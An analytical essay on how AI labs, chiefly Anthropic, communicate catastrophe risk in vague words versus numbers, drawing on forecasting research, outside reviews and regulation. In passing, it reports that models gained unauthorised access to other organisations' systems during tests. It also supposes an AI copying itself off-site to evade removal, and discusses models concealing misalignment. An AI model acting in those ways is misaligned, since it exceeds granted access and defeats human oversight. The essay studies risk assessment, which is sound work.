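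Anthropic may have reasoned like this, in which case "low" is its best estimate of the probability and it now expects more harm than it did in July. But "an abundance of caution" suggests that its best estimate may still have been "very low" and that it chose the higher word to add a safety margin. In that case, it expects about as much harm as before. A reader deciding whether to worry more, or a government deciding whether to respond, would want to know which interpretation is right.

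In February, Anthropic had stated likelihood and uncertainty separately. It rated novel weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which at least tells readers that the company had a view about the likelihood and didn't fully trust it. In August it could have written "very low risk, but with more uncertainty than before", if that was what it believed.

Merging them also makes later changes ambiguous. If a future report returns to "very low", the models may have become safer, or Anthropic may have investigated the incidents and regained its confidence.

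### Multiplying and adding words

Anthropic's reports break risk down into parts and then judge each part in words. In the April update there are two parts: a model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. The August report has a more elaborate version, which Mowshowitz sets out. It divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind,

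risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

and the total for the pathways covered is the sum over the three kinds. Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, meaning that they are true by definition, but doubts that anyone knows how to work out the sum.

With numbers, the formula is simple multiplication. With words, the result depends on what each reader puts in. Suppose a reader thinks "low" could mean anything from 1% to 15%, which is a modest range given how much medical uses of "low risk" differ. If three factors are all "low", their product is between these two figures:

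- at the bottom, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 0.0001%
- at the top, 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.003375, or about 0.34%

The highest value for each factor is 15 times the lowest, so the highest product is 3,375 times the lowest. The lowest product is one in a million, and the highest is close to the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. Both readers would reach their figures by accepting every step of the same argument.

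The actual ratings are more varied than three "lows", as the headings of the August report show.

| Kind of misalignment | Main ratings in the August report |
|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low"; catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown and pervasive | Its existence is "very unlikely"; catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low"; catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" |

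Some of these phrases describe a probability and others an amount of harm. Expected harm needs a unit, such as deaths or a percentage of the worst possible outcome, and "low" doesn't have one. None of the report's eight main claims includes a rating of how much harm pervasive misalignment would do if it existed.

Using an official scale doesn't solve the problem. On the US intelligence community's scale, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 55% chance of prevention, the bottom of that scale's range for "likely", then there is a 45% chance that the harm isn't prevented. The chance that pervasive misalignment exists and nobody prevents its harm would then be between about 2% (0.05 × 0.45) and 9% (0.20 × 0.45). Not all severe misalignment would end in catastrophe, so the final risk should be lower. But if even the remaining risk were a few per cent, few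 people would call it "very low", and Anthropic almost certainly meant something smaller by "very unlikely". On the IPCC's scale, where "very unlikely" means 0 to 10%, the same calculation gives 0 to 4.5%.

The phrases are also hard to combine when Anthropic uses several pieces of evidence to support one claim. It rates pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four sub-claims, which individually make it "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but how strong depends on whether they are independent.

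If, for example, "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, the odds are 0.25 to 1 and about 0.54 to 1. A reader who would otherwise think pervasive misalignment as likely as not can multiply these odds if the four pieces of evidence are independent. The result is 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25, or about 0.018 to 1, which is a probability of just under 2%. If all four rest on the same assumption, the last three add almost nothing and the probability stays near 20%.

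According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail together if its first claim, that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, were false. An author who had to give a number for "very unlikely" would have to decide how much this dependence matters, a question that is easy to leave open without noticing when writing only the words.

Adding the ratings together also causes problems, because a sum of risks can't be smaller than any of its parts. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total must therefore be at least "low", whatever the other claims establish. If so, the argument never supported "very low" for misalignment as a whole, and the extra uncertainty in August made no difference to the label. Anthropic could reply that "low" in Claim 8 includes "very low", as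 it did below the February table, but its published wording doesn't make clear whether it does.

### Greenblatt and "keeping risk low"

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, attached numbers to Anthropic's wording. The introduction to the company's update on Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, referred to an achievable path for dealing with risk. Greenblatt took this to mean that Anthropic could keep risk low while AI advanced as fast as the company expected, and he disagreed.

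Greenblatt then defined an "achievable" path as one with more than a 10% chance of working, and "low" risk as less than a 2% existential risk from all of Anthropic's activities together, as judged in advance by a reasonable evaluator. He did not think the company had an achievable path to low risk if it was going to build powerful AI within about five years, but he thought it would likely avoid causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 15% can hold both views, since 15% is well above 2% but catastrophe is still unlikely.

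Anthropic answered that it had meant only that it saw an achievable path to fixing the specific alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview, not necessarily all future ones. By 10 April it had edited the passage to say so and listed the change at the front of the document.

This exchange took three days and clarified which risks the sentence covered, but not what "low" meant. The revised passage still contains the phrase "if we are to keep risks low", with neither Greenblatt's 2% nor another figure to define it. Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary if people at Anthropic would count a 5% risk as low, but if they also mean 2% by "low", the disagreement is about how dangerous the next five years will be.

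Greenblatt's definition also concerns total risk, while Anthropic rates the risk separately in each report. Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months. Suppose it publishes two a year for five years, all with the same rating and each covering a new and separate risk. If the rating means 1%, the total risk over ten reports is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. To keep the total under Greenblatt's 2%, the rating would have to mean about 0.2%. Even if all ten reports correctly rated the risk "very low", readers wouldn't know whether the company had kept the total low.

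### Published reasoning and outside review

The strongest point in favour of Anthropic's approach is how much it publishes besides the rating. The August report has numbered claims, supporting sub-claims, a list of limitations and a review by Claude, Anthropic's model. If the company had released only the figure "0.5%", outsiders would know what it believed but couldn't judge whether the belief was sensible. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of the reports at first, now praises the company for disclosing alarming information that it didn't have to. The numbered claims let him accept the claim about hidden abilities for now but reject the claim that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. He still considers "low" the right overall rating.

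METR has gone further and disputed the support for a rating. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the automated research section of the February report, one of the text it first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. Even in the updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". They could make this objection without a numerical definition of "very low", because an argument can have gaps whatever its conclusion means.

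Six months later METR examined the same section of the August report, this time with access to a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were "low", but considered it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

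It isn't clear how much METR's view changed between the two reviews. Reviewers who put the risk at 2% throughout could have objected to "very low" in May and agreed with "low" in November. They could also have raised or lowered their estimate in between. The disagreement about the threshold is easier to understand. Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed its automated research threshold partly by whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. People who disagree about how to measure that are still arguing about the same thing.

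How much an outside review shows also depends on its terms. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers disclosed this and added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so.

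In February Anthropic wrote that, taking into account the risks it rated "low", its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". That conclusion depends on the size of the risk. A 0.01% chance of a global catastrophe might be worth accepting for large benefits in medicine and science, but a 5% chance almost certainly would not be. Even readers who agreed with every argument in the report could not check the conclusion without knowing roughly where between those figures the company placed the risk.

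A reviewer can agree with a rating and still have a different estimate of the risk from the company's. Both reviews of the 2025 pilot endorsed its "very low" rating, but Kent's board had also agreed on "serious possibility" without agreeing on the odds. Anthropic and its reviewers could check for this problem by writing down their own probability estimates before they compare drafts.

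## Whether a vague forecast can be held to account

Outside reviewers can find gaps in the argument for a rating such as "low", but they can't say years later whether the rating was right unless they know what range "low" covered. People can hold a forecaster to account by scoring forecasts against events, checking whether the forecasts fit together over time, or asking the forecaster to commit to an action if the risk reaches a stated level. All three are hard to do with undefined phrases and much easier with numbers, although scores for forecasts of human extinction are almost useless.

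### Scoring forecasts against events

Forecasting researchers commonly grade probabilities with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and the stated probability, averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2017. A forecaster who said 60% would score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he lost it and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he didn't. Assad was still president at the end of 2017, so the higher score applies.

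A poor score on one forecast doesn't show bad judgement, because events with a 60% probability fail to happen 40% of the time. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) describes a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck. But if generals win only half of the battles they give a 70% chance of winning, they are clearly overconfident.

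The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 10% or 50% would raise it to 0.25, which is worse.

Nobody can score "it could happen" this way, because the phrase fits whether or not the event happens. A scorer would have to supply a probability, and that choice would decide the result. A generous scorer could take "could" to mean 90% whenever the event happened and 10% whenever it didn't, which gives a nearly perfect score of 0.01 each time. A hostile scorer could do the opposite and get 0.81. Taking "could" to mean 50% every time gives 0.25 whatever happens, so the score wouldn't measure the forecaster's judgement.

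### How much accuracy phrases lose

When a phrase has a published range of probabilities, a scorer can use the middle of that range as the forecast. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 people in the study made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

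The volunteers had given percentages. The researchers rounded each one to the middle of the band that a phrase would cover, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The "superforecasters" in the table are the top 2% of performers in each year.

| Vocabulary | Levels | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
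| Official American phrases (2015) | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Phrases with bands of equal width | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| "Low", "moderate" and "high confidence" | 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Verbs such as "we assess" | 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The losses for superforecasters look very large partly because their original scores were close to zero. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding 2% to 25%, the middle of the lower half of the scale, raises the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as high.

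Most forecasters lost almost no accuracy with the official phrases. An analyst who uses a published scale with seven levels can therefore be nearly as accountable as one who gives percentages. The large losses came from vocabularies with two or three levels, which are closer to how people usually talk about AI catastrophe. An undefined phrase is worse than any vocabulary in the table, because a scorer doesn't know which probability band to assign it.

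The results for low probabilities, which matter most for AI catastrophe, were mixed. The lowest of the seven equal bands ran from 0 to 14%. Rounding superforecasters' estimates within that band made their scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, rounding made scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly improved the median score. So superforecasters could usefully distinguish between probabilities such as 2% and 10%, while many other people's distinctions at that end of the scale added little.

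Friedman and colleagues didn't test whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.001%. The volunteers also made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, so the results don't show how much precision makes sense for a forecast about 2100. But people seem able to learn to use finer levels. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of training in probability, and they could use more levels than those without it. Education and skill with numbers made little difference.

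### Scoring intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts can keep the same kind of record for their ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. In internal versions of their reports from 2005 to 2011, the analysts attached numbers to their forecasts, such as 1/10 for "very unlikely". The finished reports contained only the words. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged which of the forecast events had happened.

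The analysts' 1,514 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074. Someone who gave the overall frequency of the events as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

With numbers, it was also possible to see that the analysts were too cautious, which would have been very hard to detect from words. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if readers had treated 75% as 90% and 25% as 10%. Adjusting the whole scale this way reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

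Vague wording kept many forecasts out of the study. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to translate into numbers. Of the forecasts with numbers, about 20% described the event so loosely that the experts couldn't say clearly whether it had happened. Dario Amodei's forecast of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" might well have the same problem.

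The Canadian analysts did much better than the political experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had studied earlier. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but worried about "apple-orange comparisons". The analysts may have had easier questions because they decided what to forecast in their own reports. The study is still good evidence that scoring real intelligence work is practical. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are.

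If a document makes its forecasts only in words, researchers can ask readers what probabilities it implies and score those against what happened. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) calls this the Inferred Probability Method and applies it to 14 documents about complex political subjects. Researchers could do the same with AI laboratories' risk reports, at least for events that people would survive.

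However, the resulting score depends on the readers as well as the author. If five readers infer 20%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 80% from "serious possibility", the average is 49%, which might not be close to what the author meant. Readers also tend to infer what they already believe. When intelligence analysts later inferred probabilities from a set of reports, their answers correlated strongly with their own forecasts of the same events. An author whose forecast scores badly can also say that the readers misunderstood it.

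### Consistency over time

People can learn something about a forecaster before the outcome is known by checking whether forecasts made at different times are consistent. Suppose Evan Hubinger had put the chance of human extinction by 2036 at exactly 10%, with the same risk every year. That is about 1% a year, so if humanity survives to 2031, the remaining risk up to 2036 should be about 5%. If he still says 10% in 2031, he must think the yearly risk is about twice as high as he used to, and an interviewer could ask him why.

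Someone who calls extinction a "serious risk" in both 2026 and 2031 might have doubled or halved their estimate in between. An interviewer would have no reason to ask what changed, because the words are the same.

A longer series of numbers allows a stricter test, because a good forecaster's changes shouldn't be predictable. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. An estimate that rises from 5% to 8%, then to 12% and 17%, suggests the forecaster keeps reacting too slowly to the evidence, though four numbers could also follow this pattern by chance.

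The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 how to use the size of a forecaster's changes to detect whether they change their mind too much. If a forecaster starts at a probability p and updates correctly, the squares of the changes should add up on average to no more than p × (1 − p). Starting at 10%, that limit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10% and up to 30% again has made three changes of 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.12, more than a consistent forecaster should expect over the whole life of the question. A forecaster who updates correctly could still exceed the limit once, but a group of researchers who exceed it on average are overreacting to the news.

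These tests can catch inconsistency, but they can't show that a consistent forecaster is right. Someone who says 0.1% every year for good reasons looks the same as someone who says it out of stubbornness. The tests also work only if the event is defined the same way each time. If "doom" means extinction one year and loss of control the next, a change in the number may only reflect the new definition.

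### Commitments to act

A laboratory could promise to stop training a model if its estimate of the risk of catastrophe exceeded 1%. If it later published an estimate of 3% and kept training, anyone could see that it had broken the promise. A promise to stop when the risk is "no longer low" is much weaker, because the laboratory can decide afterwards that the new risk still counts as low. Readers couldn't tell from Anthropic's August 2026 rating of "low" how close the risk was to any such limit.

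A numerical limit on risk doesn't work well if the company that must obey it also estimates the risk. Stopping would be very expensive, so a company with a 1% limit has a strong reason to arrive at 0.9%. Outside forecasters could make the estimate instead, or the company could publish their estimate beside its own. Even without outside forecasters, critics can dispute an estimate of 0.9% because it is a definite claim.

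A commitment also doesn't have to include a probability. A company might promise to stop if a model can carry out a particular cyberattack without help, or if AI doubles the pace of its research. Outsiders can check a test result much more easily than a belief about the future. But such a commitment doesn't show how much risk the company considers acceptable. Two companies could adopt the same test even if one thinks a model just below the limit has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks the chance is 5%.

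### Why people choose words that nobody can check

In a passage headed "The Lurking Weasel", Kent wrote that intelligence analysts, like everyone else, hate making difficult estimates, so they turn to an expression such as "serious possibility", which "absolves us completely of the responsibility". He also disliked "apparently", "suggests" and "reportedly", because they hide who is making the judgement. An analyst who writes that something "appears" to be the case becomes "everybody or nobody at all". Kent wanted each key judgement to be "unmistakably ours".

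Kent thought the people who ask for estimates were partly to blame. If analysts said a question was impossible to answer, officials would ask what they were paid for. So the analysts would write that something was probable "but only if" several other things happened, without estimating how likely those things were.

Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, call this kind of language "vague verbiage". To address it, they recommend tournaments, which require numerical forecasts of specific events. Tournaments remove the choice that worried Kent. The executives whose opinions on AI catastrophe are most widely quoted face no such requirement, and can say "non-zero" as long as interviewers accept it.

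Vague words may also help people mislead themselves. In 2009 David Piercey published experimental work, set in accounting, on people who had a reason to prefer one conclusion. Their judgements moved further towards that conclusion when they assessed the probability in words than in numbers, probably because people can stretch the meaning of a word without feeling that they have changed their assessment. Employees of an AI laboratory who rate the risk of their own product are in a similar position, with far more money at stake, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

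Calling an event "unlikely" appears to be riskier for a speaker's reputation than giving a number, though many people assume that vague phrases are safer. In experiments published in 2019, Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark gave people an expert's forecast of an improbable event and then told them that the event had happened. The expert's credibility suffered least when the forecast had been numerical, whether a single number or a range. Jenkins and Harris later found that "unlikely", which suggests the event won't happen, does more damage than a phrase such as "a small chance", which suggests it could.

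People who have been thinking about why an event won't happen probably feel misled when it does. It is unfair to judge the expert by that reaction, because one in five events with a 20% probability should happen. Even so, a laboratory that thinks a serious AI accident is improbable would probably protect its reputation better by giving a number than by calling the accident "unlikely".

In Teigen's oil-price study, a forecaster got more credit after the event for saying "possible" than for using a phrase that conveyed a higher probability. A speaker who mainly wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to say "could", even though it is one of the least informative words.

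### Forecasts of extinction

The best objection is that nobody will score a forecast of human extinction in time for the score to be useful. No one would be left to calculate it after an extinction, and each year that humanity survives provides very little evidence about whose forecast was right.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.01% a year and another puts it at 2% a year. The chance of surviving ten years is 99.9% (0.9999¹⁰) on the first estimate and 81.7% (0.98¹⁰) on the second. Ten safe years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of 99.9 ÷ 81.7, or about 1.2. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should then give the lower one a 55% chance. That is a small change after a decade, given that the estimates differ by a factor of 200.

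The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. A factor of 10 would be fairly strong evidence.

| Estimates compared | Factor favouring the lower one after 10 safe years | Safe years needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.1% a year | 1.01 | About 2,600 |
| 0.01% and 1% a year | 1.1 | About 230 |
| 0.01% and 2% a year | 1.2 | About 115 |
| 0.01% and 10% a year | 2.9 | About 22 |

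Only the most alarming forecasts can be tested within a working life. Good evidence against a risk of 1% a year, which is roughly Hubinger's floor of 10% in a decade, would take more than two centuries to collect. The calculation also assumes a constant risk. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable, so they can reasonably say that a safe decade before those systems exist is even weaker evidence.

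Scoring forecasts of extinction could give forecasters who care about their scores a reason to understate the danger. Anyone alive to calculate a Brier score will record that extinction did not happen, so a forecast of 0% will always get the best score.

This objection defeats the simplest argument for numbers, that they let us find out who was right about extinction. But it applies to words at least as much, since ten safe years don't make "serious risk" any less plausible either. We can still judge forecasters in other ways, and the most useful is to ask them about events that would come sooner.

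People who disagree about extinction often disagree about earlier events too. For example, a worried forecaster might give a 40% chance that, within three years, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and evade removal for a month, while a less worried one gives 5%. If it happens, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by a factor of 40 ÷ 5 = 8. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the less worried one by a factor of 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6. Five independent questions like this, all with the answer "no", would give a factor of about 10, so the forecasters would learn as much in three years as from more than a century of survival.

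A person who refuses to give a p(doom) could still answer such questions. Readers would learn whether that person's judgement about AI was any good, though not their estimate of the risk of extinction.

The short-range questions from the 2022 tournament haven't separated superforecasters from domain experts. Forecasters may agree about the next few years and disagree only about what happens once AI is far more capable. The questions may also not be independent, since a single delay in AI progress could make the answer to all five "no". And skill at predicting next year's AI systems may not carry over to predicting whether much stronger ones will kill everyone.

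Consistency checks and commitments to act don't depend on waiting for extinction, so the objection applies less to them. Researchers can check a series of p(doom) estimates for predictable or excessive changes. A commitment to stop at a stated risk takes effect before the catastrophe, when it could still help. These methods can show whether people revise their estimates sensibly and act on their stated beliefs, but not whether the true risk is 0.01% or 2% a year.

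### What the EU's Code of Practice accepts

Developers of advanced AI models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers "systemic" risks, including large-scale harms. Companies that sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative".

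The Code's examples of estimates include a rating of "moderate" or "critical", a pairing of "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a percentage range alongside a range of damage in euros. The rule on estimates doesn't require a company that writes "unlikely" to publish the range of probabilities it means. One company could use the word for a 30% chance and another for a 0.1% chance, and both estimates would be in an accepted format.

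The rules on action are stricter. Companies must define "measurable" risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. They may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess it again. So the Code ties action mainly to capabilities, which outsiders can test, and lets companies choose how to express the probability of harm.

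This makes sense for a regulator that doubts whether anyone can estimate these probabilities well, but it conflicts with another part of the Code. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can't measure the accuracy of "unlikely" unless it has recorded what the word meant. If it rated 20 incidents "unlikely" and four of them happened, its ratings matched the outcomes if "unlikely" meant 20%, but were far too low if it meant 1%.

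The European Commission could fix this without banning words by asking each company to attach a range to every probability phrase it uses. The Code already requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and the company may give this estimate as a time range or probability distribution. Unlike estimates of extinction risk, these forecasts will resolve within a few years, so the Commission could start scoring them soon.

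### Anthropic's share prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to investors in a prospectus, and they can be sued if it is misleading. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages were about risk, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings.

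ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full text of the filing's main sentence about catastrophe, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI systems "could" pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

This sentence contains almost every device that Kent complained about. It reports other people's concerns without giving Anthropic's own view. "Could" gives no probability, and "pose risks" adds further uncertainty, since a risk is already something that may not happen. The danger also depends on a lack of appropriate safeguards, and the sentence gives no probability for that either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.001% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with every word.

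Anthropic's chief executive has been much more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's p(doom) as 10% to 25%. A prospective shareholder would learn far more about what he believes from his interviews than from the prospectus. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company is playing down the danger quite a lot. Mills calls the document "unusually candid". Both descriptions are fair, because companies very rarely mention the end of humanity in a prospectus, but Anthropic did so without saying how likely it was.

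Before the filing, The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that Hubinger's public estimate would make it awkward for the company to understate the risk, because one of its senior researchers would be on record contradicting it. The phrase "within our organization" avoids that problem because it is consistent with Hubinger's "over 10%" without adopting it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had joked in September that an AI company might tell investors there was "no guarantee" that its products would not cause the collapse of civilisation, which is about as informative about likelihood as the filing's actual sentence.

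Securities law encourages companies to describe risks without numbers. A company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving out a risk than for mentioning one that never happens, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything that "could" go wrong. Investors could sue over a published number if they later learned that the company's staff had privately estimated a higher one.

Vague warnings don't protect a company completely. American courts generally give little weight to boilerplate, and expect a warning to address the specific danger that later harmed investors. They may also treat "could" as misleading if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for allegedly warning of possible privacy problems without disclosing a serious one it had already found. Anthropic's prospectus does report some past incidents,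 including four models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. But these rules concern whether a warning is specific and up to date, and don't require a company to say whether "could" means 1% or 50%.

The law also exists to protect investors' money. The prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This matters to shareholders, but such an incident could also harm people who own no shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. A government that created one could require it to include a probability for each major risk, with a defined event and a deadline.

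In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is important enough for a company to disclose to investors depends on how probable it is and how large its effects would be. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have had to consider, at least roughly, how likely a catastrophe was, but the law didn't require them to publish their estimate.

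## The arguments for declining to give a number

Anthropic's lawyers had commercial reasons to leave a probability out of the prospectus, but people who aren't selling shares also decline to give one. When an interviewer asked the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for his p(doom), he refused because he was "not particularly confident" in his answer. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post about objections to the term, Nanda also thinks that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. These are good reasons to distrust a number, but it is harder to show that a vague phrase would serve readers better.

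### Guesses that readers take for measurements

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Everyone would ask for their evidence, and they think figures for AI extinction deserve the same response. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement.
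2. For AI extinction there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory, and a good record on elections doesn't show skill at forecasting extinction.
3. The published figures are therefore guesses.
4. People trust a risk estimate more when it has a number attached.
5. Governments must be able to justify costly restrictions to the people who bear the cost, so they shouldn't base them on guesses that look like measurements.

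One argument for declining to give a number is that nobody can estimate the risk of AI catastrophe the way astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the rare large ones that would cause a global catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor overstate part of the case when they claim that a track record could never expose someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except for never going below 1%, and calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell them apart by Brier score. But they assume that the two answer different questions, and that only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A direct test needs far fewer forecasts. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably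 too high, because if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The harder problem is still that skill on those 300 questions may not carry over to AI.

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) disputes the assumption that a number claims more evidence than a word. The probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction, because a probability expresses likelihood, not confidence. A listener can ask how confident the speaker is. In his view, "unlikely" is also a probability, on a scale with far fewer levels. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", though the second would require breaking the known laws of physics.

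Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone with no knowledge at all should give AI destroying the world a 50% chance. That person could just as well list three outcomes (AI destroys the world, damages it or does neither) and give each a one-third chance. His reply doesn't need this claim, because everyone in the debate knows something relevant, such as that earlier technologies haven't destroyed the world.

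Words can also hide how differently two people see the same event. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, another puts it at 10%, and both call it "possible". The first gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a country's power grid for a day, and the second gives 80%. When such an attack happens, both say they are more worried. If they are consistent, each person's new estimate of extinction can be at most the old one divided by the probability they gave the attack. The first person's estimate could therefore rise a hundredfold, to 0.01%, but the second's could rise only to 12.5%. The attack may have overturned the first person's view of AI, while the second more or less expected it.

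Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth step is about how people react to a number rather than what the number means, and researchers can test it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) showed fictional military decisions to 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and to more than 1,400 people recruited online. In one scenario, special forces could try to rescue three American aid workers from a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, the soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Both versions included a warning that the judgements were subjective and the information incomplete.

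The officials who saw numbers were less keen to act and more interested in waiting for more information, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created false confidence. The table shows the average answers of 199 officials on a seven-point scale.

| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the rescue | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

The online participants were also less willing to act when they saw numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who read about three different operations, the overall difference in support for acting was small enough to be due to chance.

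Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers made people more cautious. The numbers may have made the plan's weakness easier to see. "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds promising, but 80% of 65% is 52%, so the rescue had almost an even chance of failing, and the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages if it failed.

This is good evidence that numbers don't generally make officials reckless. It is weaker evidence about AI extinction, because the lowest probability in the rescue scenario was 35%, and because a p(doom) often reaches the public in a headline with no warning attached. It is also unclear what caution would mean for AI policy. Officials who are less willing to approve a proposed action might be slower to let a company release a model, but also slower to regulate the company.

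Numbers don't always make a speaker more credible, either. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) confirmed in two experiments that numbers protect a forecaster's credibility when an improbable event happens. But when the event didn't happen, forecasters who had used words were more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

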